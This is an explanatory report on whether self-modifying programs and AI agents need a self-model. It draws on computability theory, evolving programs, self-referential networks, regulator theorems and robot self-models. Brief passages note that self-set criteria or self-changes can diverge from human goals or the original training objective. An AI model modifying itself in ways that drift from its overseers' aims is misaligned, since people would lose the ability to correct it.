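# Does self-modification require a self-model? Answers from computability theory and reflective programming

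## What do self-modification, self-reference and self-model mean?

In computing, self-modification occurs when a system's own operation changes the program, parameters or structure that determine its later behaviour. Examples include a virus that rewrites its own instructions to escape detection, an AI agent that edits its standing instructions after a failed task, and a sorting routine that adjusts a setting after timing itself. Self-improvement is the narrower case in which the change raises performance on a stated measure. It is an old question whether a self-modifying system needs a copy of its own program, a representation of how that program behaves, or neither.

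Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in September 1966 that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had a "rudimentary understanding" of how it solves problems and could recognise an improvement when it found one. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes in full a further sentence, in which the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself". Minsky named two requirements, a model and a way of recognising improvement, and a system can have either without the other. The word "substantially" allows for small improvements that need no understanding.

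### Programs as data

A modern computer keeps its programs in the same memory as its data. Each program is stored as a string of symbols, which another program can copy, search or edit. An interpreter is a program that takes the text of a program and an input, and carries out the instructions one after another. A machine is universal if it can do this for any program. Turing (1950) pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, was universal because, with enough storage and speed and the right programming, it could have mimicked any other digital machine.

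A program's own code is a string like any other. If a program can edit the file that contains its code, it can edit itself, and the next time the interpreter reads that file, a different program runs. The version that runs after a modification is called the successor. The same applies to neural networks, except that most of what determines their behaviour is a large table of numbers, the parameters, rather than readable text.

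Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to current AI agents in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They write an agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ denotes the parameters of the underlying AI model and Σₜ the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Self-improvement is then a lasting update to either part that results from the agent's own operation, so a conversation history that disappears when the task ends does not count. The update can be direct, as when the agent edits its own prompt, or indirect, as when a training procedure adjusts the parameters using data from the agent's behaviour.

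Their survey opens by calling self-improvement inherently self-referential, a capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify one's own workings. But the formal definition requires only that the agent runs, the run produces a signal, and an update rule commits a change. The formula leaves the scaffold open to inspection but doesn't require the agent to inspect it.

### Five grades of self-representation

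Between "nothing" and "full self-knowledge" lie several quite different things that a system can have.

1. Write access and an evaluation signal, and no representation beyond that. Write access is the ability to alter some part of oneself, with or without any description of that part. An evaluation signal is any measurement that tells a better version from a worse one.
2. A name or pointer: a label or memory address that picks out the system or one of its parts.
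3. A self-description: a copy of the system's own code, available to it as data.
4. A functional self-model: an internal structure that the system uses to answer questions about how it behaves, or would behave if changed.
5. Self-location: knowing that a given description, file or process is oneself.

Names and self-descriptions are both forms of syntactic self-reference, which a system can have even if it can't tell what the thing referred to does. Syntactic self-reference is easy to achieve. The recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can obtain its own code without being given it. Some programming languages also keep a program's description of itself in sync with the running program, so that a change to either one changes the other. This link is called causal connection.

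In the fourth grade, "model" has the sense Minsky gave it in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). An object X is a model of an object Y, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use X to answer the questions about Y that interest B. Minsky insisted that this relation has three places, so nothing is a model without a user and a set of questions. In a self-model, the system is both the user and the thing modelled, and the model is part of the system or something it can consult.

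On this definition, a listing of a system's own source code is a good model for some questions, such as whether the program contains a loop. It is close to useless for others, such as how long the program will take on a list of ten thousand names, unless the system can work out the answer, for example with an interpreter. Minsky noted that a machine can hold a complete description of itself and an interpreter that uses it to calculate what the machine would do in a hypothetical situation. Together, these can serve as a functional self-model, at least for questions that the interpreter can settle in the time available.

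Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make much the same distinction between a structural description, such as the blueprint a self-copying machine uses to build its offspring, and a representation of how the system handles inputs, makes errors and could improve.

The grades need not come in this order. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without any readout of their neurons, so they have a functional self-model but no self-description. They also carry their DNA, which Yampolskiy likens to source code, without understanding how it gives rise to their intelligence. An operating system can give a running program its process number, which locates the program exactly but doesn't describe how it works. And a program may analyse a file containing its own code in great detail, with nothing to indicate that the code is its own.

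Authors also use these words differently, which causes confusion. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure, calls a system self-referential if it can analyse, modify and evaluate itself, which covers most of the list above. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case imagines a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror, reads its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so there is no infinite regress of copies within copies. Case calls it a complete, low-level "self model". By the definitions here it is a self-description, and what the robot can do with it depends on what else its builder included.

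### A sorting program that tunes itself

A small example helps distinguish these concepts. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and slides each into place among those already sorted. On average, each new item passes half of the items before it, so sorting n items takes about n²/4 steps. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half, then merges the sorted pieces. There are log₂ n rounds of halving, so if each round takes four steps per item, the total is 4n log₂ n. Insertion sort therefore takes fewer steps than merge sort on short lists but far more on long ones.

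| Items in list | Insertion sort (n²/4) | Merge sort (4n log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| 108 | 2,916 | 2,918 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 39,863 |

Suppose a program looks at the length of each list once, uses insertion sort below a cutoff and merge sort from the cutoff up:

```
CUTOFF = 16

def sort(items):
    if len(items) < CUTOFF:
        return insertion_sort(items)
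    return merge_sort(items)
```

Sixteen is a realistic starting threshold. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) reports that the first implementation of C++'s standard sort switched to insertion sort below 16 elements. With the costs in the table, though, 16 is too low, because the program uses the slower method for every list of 16 to 108 items. The program can fix this in at least four ways.

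The program can tune its cutoff by guessing. A tuning routine repeatedly draws a random number, say 70, sorts the same batch of lists with the cutoff at 16 and at 70, and keeps whichever cutoff took fewer steps. The routine needs only write access to one number and an evaluation signal. It contains no information that the number is a cutoff or that the program sorts anything, and it would tune the brightness of a screen just as well, given a suitable measurement.

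The weak point is the measurement. If no list in the test batch has more than 50 items, every cutoff above 50 makes the program do the same work, so random noise in the timings may leave it with a cutoff of 6,000. The first list of 5,000 items then takes 6.25 million steps to sort, where merge sort would have needed about 246,000. Guessing also means running bad candidates, which is harmless when sorting test lists but may not be in other tasks.

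A program can modify itself by following a pointer. If it holds the memory address of the cutoff as data, it can look up the current value and overwrite it, and if it holds the addresses of several settings, it can choose among them. The guessing routine had no such choice because its one target was fixed in advance. But an address doesn't indicate which value would be better, so the program still has to get the new number from trials or another source. The pointer also becomes stale if a later version of the program keeps the cutoff in a different place, and the program then overwrites whatever is now at the old address.

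The program can rewrite its own source. It opens its source file, finds the line `CUTOFF = 16`, changes the number, saves the file and has the interpreter run the result. For this it needs a self-description, permission to change the file, and the ability to edit the right 16 without changing another that sets, for instance, the size of a buffer. A mistake can produce a successor that does not run. But the program can also make much larger changes this way. It could replace merge sort with another algorithm, or rewrite the tuning routine itself.

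The source text does not contain the best cutoff for switching between sorting methods, so a program with perfect access to its own text would still have to learn something about the compiler and the machine. In *Is Rust C++-fast?*, Ivanov (2022) timed insertion sort against merge sort on random lists. In C++, merge sort became faster somewhere between 400 and 500 elements without compiler optimisation, and between 700 and 800 when the same code was compiled with optimisation. Ivanov also tested hybrids of the two methods, written to be equivalent in C++ and Rust. Of the cutoffs tried, 128 performed best in C++ and 16 in Rust.

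Finally, the program can calculate the best cutoff, using the two running-time formulas as a model of itself. It sets them equal, n²/4 = 4n log₂ n, and divides by n/4 to get n = 16 log₂ n. It puts a guess of 100 into the right-hand side and gets 106.3, then puts in 106.3 and gets 107.7, and the values settle at about 108. The program does this without sorting any lists, and it can also predict the running time with a cutoff of 5,000 without trying it. It needs the formulas and a way to change the constant, but not a copy of its source.

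The answer is only as accurate as the formulas. If merge sort actually takes 2n log₂ n steps on the machine, the true crossover is near 44, and a program that relies on its model will take 2,500 steps to sort a list of 100 items that merge sort could order in about 1,330. A model can also be wrong about how the program is built. Many real sorting routines check the cutoff again each time they split a list, and use insertion sort on the pieces that fall below it. One split then takes 4n steps and leaves two halves that together take n²/8 steps to sort by insertion. The total is less than n²/4 once n exceeds 32, so the right cutoff for that program is 32 rather than 108, even though the two formulas are unchanged.

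Engineers who face this problem have tended to rely on measurement. *PetaBricks* (Ansel, Chan and colleagues, 2009) presents a language in which the programmer lists several algorithms for a task and leaves the choice open. The compiled program times combinations of them on the machine at hand and writes a configuration file that controls its later runs, which makes it a modest case of self-modification. The C++ library sort it examined switched algorithms at a fixed cutoff of 15 elements, and in the paper's tests cutoffs of around 60 to 150 ran much faster.

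Ansel and colleagues' tuner chose insertion sort for fewer than 75 items on one core of a server, fewer than 600 on eight cores of the same server, and fewer than 150 on a laptop processor. On the eight-core machine, settings tuned on a different make of server ran 2.35 times slower than settings tuned on the machine itself. They concluded that no single fixed cutoff would work well everywhere. Their program found good cutoffs through timed trials, without a formula to predict its own running time.

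### Three questions in one

Whether self-modification requires a self-model can be divided into three questions: what a system needs in order to change itself at all, to improve reliably, and to know before making a change that the change is good. The random tuner can change itself, and it can improve reliably if its test lists resemble the lists it will meet later. But it cannot determine in advance whether a change is good, because it can evaluate a cutoff only by running it. Turing considered all three questions in 1950, when he argued that a machine can be "its own subject matter". He suggested that it might help to write its own programs, change them after observing the results of its behaviour, and predict the effect of alterations in its own structure.

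The strongest recent case for "yes" comes from Zhang and colleagues, who prove that a finite, self-contained program can turn itself into any other program only if it has a description of its whole body and an interpreter to expand that description. This answers a demanding version of the first question. The random tuner is not a counterexample, because it can only become a sorting program with a different cutoff. On the second question, they conjecture that recursive self-modification, in which each version produces the next, can continue without human help only if the system that starts it can simulate its own code. They say explicitly that neither the proof nor the conjecture guarantees that a given change will improve performance, so the third question remains open.

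## Can a system improve itself with no representation of itself?

The sorting program that tuned its cutoff by guessing used a method called blind variation and selection, where "blind" means that nothing steers the changes towards useful ones. The general method fits in a few lines:

```
while True:
    candidate = random_change(settings)
    if score(candidate) > score(settings):
        settings = candidate
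```

If the score is exact, the program can never get worse on it, and it gets better whenever a random change helps. So a program can sometimes improve itself without any representation of itself.

How far the method can go depends on how rare the useful changes are. Suppose three changes would help, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up in any trial. If each helps by itself, the loop keeps them as they appear and has all three after about 180 trials on average. If they help only in combination, all three must turn up in the same trial, which takes a million trials on average.

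### Programs that improve through copying errors

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, applied the method to whole programs. Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It searched memory for the marker patterns at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a free block of that length, and copied itself there one instruction at a time.

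The simulator introduces variation by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copy, and further bits at random across the whole memory. Selection occurs because memory is limited. When it is about 80% full, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts removing programs, oldest first, though a program that causes errors moves up the queue. Programs that copy themselves quickly leave more copies behind.

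Programs of many other lengths soon appeared, including these:

| Length in instructions | How the program gets copied |
|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | Copies itself, taking 839 steps the first time |
| 79 | Copies itself, and in some cases resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 45 | Has no copying routine and runs a neighbour's |
| 51 | Also runs a neighbour's routine, and can persist among resistant programs |
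| 61 | Copies itself only beside similar programs, which pass control to one another |
| 27 | Intercepts control as it passes between cooperating programs |
| 22 | Copies itself in 146 steps, the shortest program to emerge in runs that favoured small size |

The 22-instruction program is nearly six times as fast as the ancestor, and only part of the gain comes from having less to copy. The ancestor takes about 10.5 steps per instruction. At that rate 22 instructions would take 231 steps, but the shorter program takes fewer. In one long run, a 36-instruction program emerged that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. Where the simulator favoured large programs, some grew past 23,000 instructions.

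A Tierra program has a little more than write access. Its markers point to its own beginning and end, and it reads its code as data in order to copy it. But it has no representation of what the code does. Even a fault in how it measures itself need not stop it from reproducing. The 45-instruction parasite arose when a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the pattern that marks a program's end. The mutant measured its length as 45 and copied only that much, and its offspring spread by running their neighbours' copying routines. In another run, Ray found programs that had lost their end marker and instead measured the distance to a marker in the middle and doubled it.

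No Tierra program compares itself with its offspring or has access to a score. The simulator flips the bits, allocates processor time and removes programs, so selection comes from the programs' environment. Ray nevertheless argues that the programs determine their own standard of fitness. Most simulations of evolution select which individuals to copy by a criterion that the programmer wrote. In Tierra, a program spreads only if it gets itself copied, and what helps it do so depends on its neighbours. Once parasites appear, for example, resistance to them becomes an advantage, although nobody specified it as a goal.

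Whether this is self-improvement depends on what we count as the system. An individual program does not improve itself, because the changes that matter appear in its offspring. The population and the simulator together do change their own later behaviour, and they improve when measured by steps per copy. They may not improve on other measures. For example, the 45-instruction parasite spreads well but cannot reproduce alone. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that set their own criteria might be useless to people, because those criteria could diverge from ours.

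Tierra also bears on Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that only a system able to simulate its own code can start an unaided chain of self-modification. The 80-instruction ancestor could not simulate anything, yet its descendants kept changing through runs of more than two billion instructions. The conjecture can hold only if Tierra's simulator, which can run any Tierra program, counts as part of the starting system.

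Selection can even remove a self-description. In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa seeded Avida, a simulated world similar to Tierra, with a program that carried an encoded description of itself and built its offspring by decoding that description, a scheme John von Neumann devised in the 1940s. Programs that copied their own memory directly soon took over, because they spent no time on decoding. One mutation was enough to produce such a program. McMullin and Hasegawa had expected von Neumann's scheme to persist, perhaps with slow changes to the code. The experiments were preliminary, and Avida makes direct copying unusually easy, since 15 instructions suffice. The result might differ in a world with some reward for carrying a description.

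### Networks that change their own weights

A neural network computes by multiplying its input by parameters called weights. Training sets these weights, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that keep changing their own weights while they run. The original design gave each weight a numbered address and gave the network extra inputs and outputs for reading and overwriting the weight at any address. In this report's terms, the network had write access and pointers.

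Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the addresses with a kind of lookup. At each step the network multiplies its weight table W by the current input. The result contains the network's ordinary output and three further items: a key k, a query q and a number β. The network then multiplies W by the key and by the query to find what its weights currently return for each. If the key returns v̄ and the query returns v, the network updates its weights by the rule

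Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here σ turns β into a strength between 0 and 1, φ turns the key into positive numbers that add up to 1, and ⊗ combines two lists of numbers into a table of the same shape as W. The update makes the key return something closer to what the query returned. In the simplest case, φ(k) picks out a single column of W. If the key returned 2, the query returned 6 and the strength is 0.5, the key returns 4 after the update. Since W also produced the key, the query and β, each change to W affects how the network makes the next one.

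This network reads parts of itself to copy values, but the rule has no step that predicts what a change will do. W might still have acquired some implicit prediction through training. Irie and colleagues could interpret little about the changes beyond their strengths, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 in the game-playing experiments. The design does not require a self-model, and nobody has established whether the trained network has one.

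The changes improve performance. In one test the network saw a stream of images from five classes, guessed the class of each, and received the correct label one step later. Midway, the images switched to a different, harder collection. The network classified 20.9% of the first examples of each new class correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, then 46.0% of the second examples and 58.0% of the tenth. A comparison design, in which one fixed network changes the weights of another, reached 54.8% on the tenth.

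Irie and colleagues also trained networks to play six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The self-modifying network scored 20.0, against 15.3 for the same network without the self-modifying part. The comparison design scored 18.6, and its difference from the self-modifying network is within the variation between runs. A version that lost its accumulated weight changes at regular intervals, during both training and testing, scored 16.1.

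Gradient descent, an outside procedure that repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces error, did most of the selecting. It set the network's starting weights over 300 million steps of play, and those weights contain the method for all later changes. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same design to learn tasks one after another, describes the starting weights as encoding a "seed" algorithm for self-modification. Once running, the network does not test a change before keeping it.

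In the image test, the network improves itself in the sense used here, because its own operation changes its weights and its accuracy rises. But people supplied the measure, the labels, and the training that made the changes useful. Irie and colleagues caution that the changes are not guaranteed to preserve the original training objective over a long run.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

There is also an old argument that successful control requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to turn this engineering advice into a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

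Conant and Ashby consider a system that takes states from a set S with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each state with an action from a set R, possibly choosing at random. The state and the action together determine an outcome in a set Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always responds to a given state with the same action.

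The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy. For example, if A and B occur 75% and 25% of the time overall, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and a shift to 85% and 15% lowers it to 0.61. The regulator was therefore not optimal. So in any given state, every action an optimal regulator uses leads to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of those actions in each state without affecting the outcomes, and it then follows a mapping from states to actions.

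Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model because the regulator's actions mirror the system's states. The standard objection is that the actions need not depend on the states at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes only that the regulator acts deterministically, and that it may take the same action in every state. For example, a valve stuck shut holds the flow from a tank at exactly zero, whatever the water level. It regulates the flow optimally and follows a mapping from water levels to actions, but nobody could use it to answer a question about the water level, so it is not a model by Minsky's definition.

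The criterion is also odd because it measures only how constant the outcome is. By this measure, a thermostat that always holds a room at 50°C is as good as one that always holds it at 20°C. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex.

Even if one accepts the word "model", the theorem concerns a model of something other than the regulator. The set S contains the states of the rest of the system, such as the positions of aircraft around an airport, not events in the control tower. Conant and Ashby's corollary was that the brain must model its environment.

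Control theorists reached a firmer result for a narrower class of systems. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle in 1976. Under this principle, if a controller drives an error to zero despite a persistent outside disturbance, and still does so after small changes in the machine it controls, then it must act on the measured error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

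Cruise control on a long, steady hill is a simple example. Suppose holding any speed on the hill takes 10 extra units of throttle, and the controller adds 5 units for every km/h the car is below its target. The car settles 2 km/h too slow, because only an error of that size produces the 10 units. A better controller keeps adding throttle while the car is too slow, then holds the throttle where it is once the error reaches zero. With no error, its stored throttle value stays constant, as a steady slope does, and this shared rule is the internal model. On hills that rose and fell regularly, the controller would need an internal oscillation at the same rate. In both cases the controller models the disturbance but contains no description of itself.

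In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) looked for a theorem that would also cover the many simple robots and simulated organisms that seem to manage without models. They let an observer decide which combined states of an agent and its environment are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of acceptable combined states that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it within that collection. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, and always imply that the agent is meeting its goal.

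Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per minute when on, and the room cools by one degree per minute when the heater is off. The heater switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Once it is cycling, each minute with the heater on starts at 19 or 20 degrees, and each minute with it off starts at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. This belief is correct and updates properly with each reading.

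The theorem covers every good regulator, but some of the resulting models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single "belief" that never changes. The model also depends partly on the observer, who chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the interpretation. In Minsky's terms, the observer is the user of the model, whereas a functional self-model requires the system itself to be the user. The model is also always of the environment, even when the agent's task is to regulate itself, as when an animal keeps its own body temperature steady.

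### What general competence requires

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about more capable agents. They show how to recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone, where a transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two possible actions and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe everything and get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n subgoals, and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

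Their method works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. An experimenter offers the agent two goals for the next 100 pulls, "the gate opens at most 30 times" or "the gate opens more than 30 times", and the agent commits to one by its first action. A competent agent commits to the goal that is more likely to succeed, so its choice indicates whether the probability is above or below roughly 30%. By changing the threshold until the choice switches, the experimenter can estimate the probability. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

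|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of up to 501 steps. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore carry more accurate information about the world.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell with goal length roughly as the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model.

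All of this is consistent with blind self-improvement. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the next state can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The random tuner is simpler still, since it has one fixed goal and plans nothing. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

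The theorem concerns a model of the environment. Whether a "world model" could also cover the agent depends partly on how the term is used. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, and its examples range from video generators to models that predict an agent's own future actions along with its observations.

The theorems give good reasons to expect a capable agent to model its world, but they don't show that it must model itself. One could try to make the theorem cover the agent by counting the agent's own parameters as part of the environment and its edits to them as actions. An agent that could reliably carry out long, varied plans for changing its parameters would then have to contain information about what its edits do, which comes close to a functional self-model. But the proof assumes that the agent's way of choosing actions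 is fixed, and self-modification changes it. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, whereas an agent that deletes its own editing routine can't return to its earlier state. Nobody appears to have proved a version without these assumptions.

### A robot that inferred its own shape

The best evidence that a self-model helps comes from an experiment that three engineers at Cornell University published in 2006. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. It started with no information about how its parts fitted together, but it had a simulator in which it could build and test possible bodies, each a flat arrangement of eight limbs.

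The robot first made a random movement and recorded how its main body tilted. A search procedure then produced 15 candidate self-models, simulated bodies that would have tilted in roughly the same way. Next, the robot looked for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since its result would best distinguish them, and performed it. After 16 rounds, it used the most accurate candidate to search in simulation for a way to move forward, then carried out the result with its real legs.

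The engineers compared the main method with two procedures that chose movements at random. One made all its movements before doing any modelling. The other alternated movement and modelling, as the main method did. All three used 16 physical movements and roughly 250,000 simulations, and the engineers ran each 30 times.

| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements, alternating with modelling | Movements chosen to separate the models |
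|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average error of the self-model | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

The last row comes from a second stage, in which the engineers removed the lower part of one leg without telling the robot which part was missing. Starting from its best earlier model, the robot repeated the same process, inferred that one leg had become shorter, and found a new gait that let it move forward again. The damaged leg was actually 9.7 cm long, so the random methods were wrong by about half its length.

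To check whether the self-models were good enough to plan with, the engineers used the best one to design 30 gaits. These gaits clearly moved the real robot forward, though the distances differed from the predictions. Thirty random behaviours produced no forward trend. But even the best procedure got the body layout wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and after the damage the robot could revise only the limb sizes in its self-model.

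All three procedures built a self-model, so comparing them shows the value of choosing informative movements but does not test the value of having a self-model. As evidence for the latter, the engineers pointed to earlier robots that needed hundreds or thousands of tests to learn or recover by physical trial and error. This robot used far fewer, 16 test movements, although the machines and tasks also differed.

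Later robots learned richer self-models from cameras. In 2022, engineers at Columbia University had a robot arm watch itself through several cameras and learn which points in space its body would occupy in any pose. The arm used this model to plan movements around obstacles. In 2025, a Columbia group built a similar model from brief video of a robot's movements, which the robot used to detect damage and adapt. A French and American team had already shown in 2015 that a robot could recover without diagnosing its injury. The team used a simulation of the intact six-legged robot to prepare a large collection of gaits. This narrowed the search, so the damaged robot had to try only a few promising gaits to find one that still worked.

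### Fewer trials

The Cornell robot still relied on variation and selection, generating candidate self-models and gaits and keeping the better ones. The self-model let it do most of this in simulation, where a fall does no harm, and save its physical movements for questions it could not answer that way.

A self-model can save many trials even if it is often wrong. Suppose that one change in 100 is an improvement, and that the self-model rejects 95% of the bad changes but also 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 8 of the 10 good changes pass, along with about 50 of the 990 bad ones. The system then runs about 58 real trials to find 8 improvements, or roughly 7 trials for each, where blind testing would need 100. However, it never tries the two good changes that its model rejected. If the model rejects a whole class of useful changes, more searching with the same model will not find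 them.

Saving trials matters little when each one is as quick and safe as sorting a batch of test lists. It matters more when each trial takes hours, wears out a machine, or can do damage that the system cannot undo. For example, a bad change could prevent any further trials by disabling the part of the system that would have restored the old version.

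## How can a program get hold of its own code?

The sorting program that rewrote its own source began by opening the file containing that source. Without such a file, a program would have to contain its own text, which seems impossible. A complete copy of the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Even the first copy would not fit, since a 100-character program has no room for both a 100-character quotation and the instruction that prints it.

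A program can store part of its text and compute the rest, so this argument's assumption that it has to store the whole text is false.

### A program that prints itself

These two lines are a complete program in the language Python:

```
t = 'print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)'
print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)
```

Line 1 stores a piece of text under the name `t`. Line 2 contains two instructions. The first, `print("t =", repr(t))`, prints `t =` and then the stored text inside quotation marks, which reproduces line 1. The second, `print(t)`, prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces line 2. The output matches the program character for character.

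The program avoids the regress because the stored text is a copy of line 2 only. It produces line 1 by adding quotation marks and `t =` to the stored text. Line 2 has 31 characters and line 1 has 37, so storing the copy only roughly doubles the program's length.

Programmers call such programs quines and have written them in dozens of languages. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 101-byte example in C from 1980. Its English version is the sentence "Print the following statement twice, the second time in quotes:", followed by the same sentence in quotation marks.

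The method also works without a function like `repr`. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss builds a self-printing program in a language with five kinds of instruction and two symbols, 1 and #. Moss first writes a program that takes any word and outputs a program that prints that word. This first program serves the same purpose as quotation marks, and the rest of the construction is the same as in Python.

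### The recursion theorem

In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that the same construction works for every computable task, a result now known as Kleene's second recursion theorem. He stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short note, but *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) discusses eighteen later results that draw on it.

Write {p}(x) for the output of the program with code p on input x. Some programs run forever on some inputs and so have no output there. Let f be any computable task that takes a program's code and an input. The theorem guarantees that there is a program z such that, for every input x,

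{z}(x) = f(z, x)

So running z on x gives the same result as running f on the code of z and x. For example, let f(p, x) be x plus the number of characters in p. Then some program z adds its own length to any number it receives. If z is 90 characters long, it outputs 95 when given 5.

The proof uses one tool, the parameter theorem, which logicians also call the S-m-n theorem. It provides a computable function S that fixes one of a program's inputs in advance. If p takes two inputs, then S(p, y) is the code of a program that takes one input and behaves as p would with y in first place:

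{S(p, y)}(x) = {p}(y, x)

In Python, S can be a simple text edit that adds a line above the text of p, made up of `t = ` followed by a quoted copy of y. The proof then has five steps.

1. Consider the task of taking t and x, computing S(t, t), and applying f to the result and x. Every part of this is computable, so some program e performs it: {e}(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x).
2. Let z = S(e, e). This is the program e with its own code fixed as its first input.
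3. By the parameter theorem, {z}(x) = {S(e, e)}(x) = {e}(e, x).
4. By the choice of e, with e in place of t, {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x).
5. Since S(e, e) is z, it follows that {z}(x) = f(z, x).

Each part of the proof has a counterpart in the two-line Python program:

| In the proof | In the self-printing program |
|---|---|
| f | The task "print this code" |
| t | The stored text |
| S(t, t) | A line with `t =` and the stored text in quotation marks, then the stored text itself |
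| e | Line 2 alone, before `t` has a value |
| z = S(e, e) | The whole program |

For any task other than printing the program, line 2 joins the program's two lines into one text and works on that text. Moss sets several such tasks as exercises, including writing a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and otherwise outputs nothing, and writing two different programs that each print the other.

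Moschovakis remarks that the proof has always seemed too short and tricky. When students asked Kleene how he found it, he answered, perhaps not seriously, that he had just "fiddled around" with the parameter theorem.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program has its own code, but it does not give a running program access to its code. The routine that tuned a sorting cutoff by guessing has no self-description, and the theorem doesn't supply one. A programmer who had the routine's text could use the proof to build a program that does the same tuning and also carries its own code, but that would be a different, longer program. The theorem shows that a self-description is easy to provide, but it doesn't imply that self-modification requires one.

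### Programming systems without self-reference

The proof relies only on S and the fact that every computable task has a program. Logicians have therefore asked what happens in programming systems that lack S. A programming system here is a numbered list of programs, with at least one for every computable task, plus a universal machine that can run any of them.

Some of these systems have no self-reference. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Friedberg constructed one in which every computable task has exactly one program. Let f(p, x) be the output of program number p + 1 on input x. If the recursion theorem held, some program z would behave exactly like program z + 1. But no two programs in Friedberg's system behave alike, so there is no such z. The system would be impractical as a programming language. A programmer could not add a comment to a program, because the result would be a second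 program for the same task.

Kleene's proof is constructive because it includes an algorithm that turns the text of f into the text of z. Case and Moelius (2011) contrast this with a weaker form of the theorem, which requires only that a suitable z exist for every task, even if no algorithm can find it.

John Case and two of his doctoral students, Greg Riccardi and Jim Royer, tried to work out what self-reference is good for by treating it as a control structure, a method for building programs out of other programs. If-then-else, for example, takes a test and two programs and builds a program that runs one or the other depending on the test. A system lacks if-then-else if no algorithm can build the combined program from these parts. That program is still on the system's list, which includes a program for every computable task, but there is no general way to find it.

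In *Machine Self-Reference*, Case describes self-reference and if-then-else as complementary. He reports that Royer's dissertation shows neither is enough to build the other, but the two together are enough to build every control structure. So a system can have a recipe for branching and none for self-reference, or the reverse.

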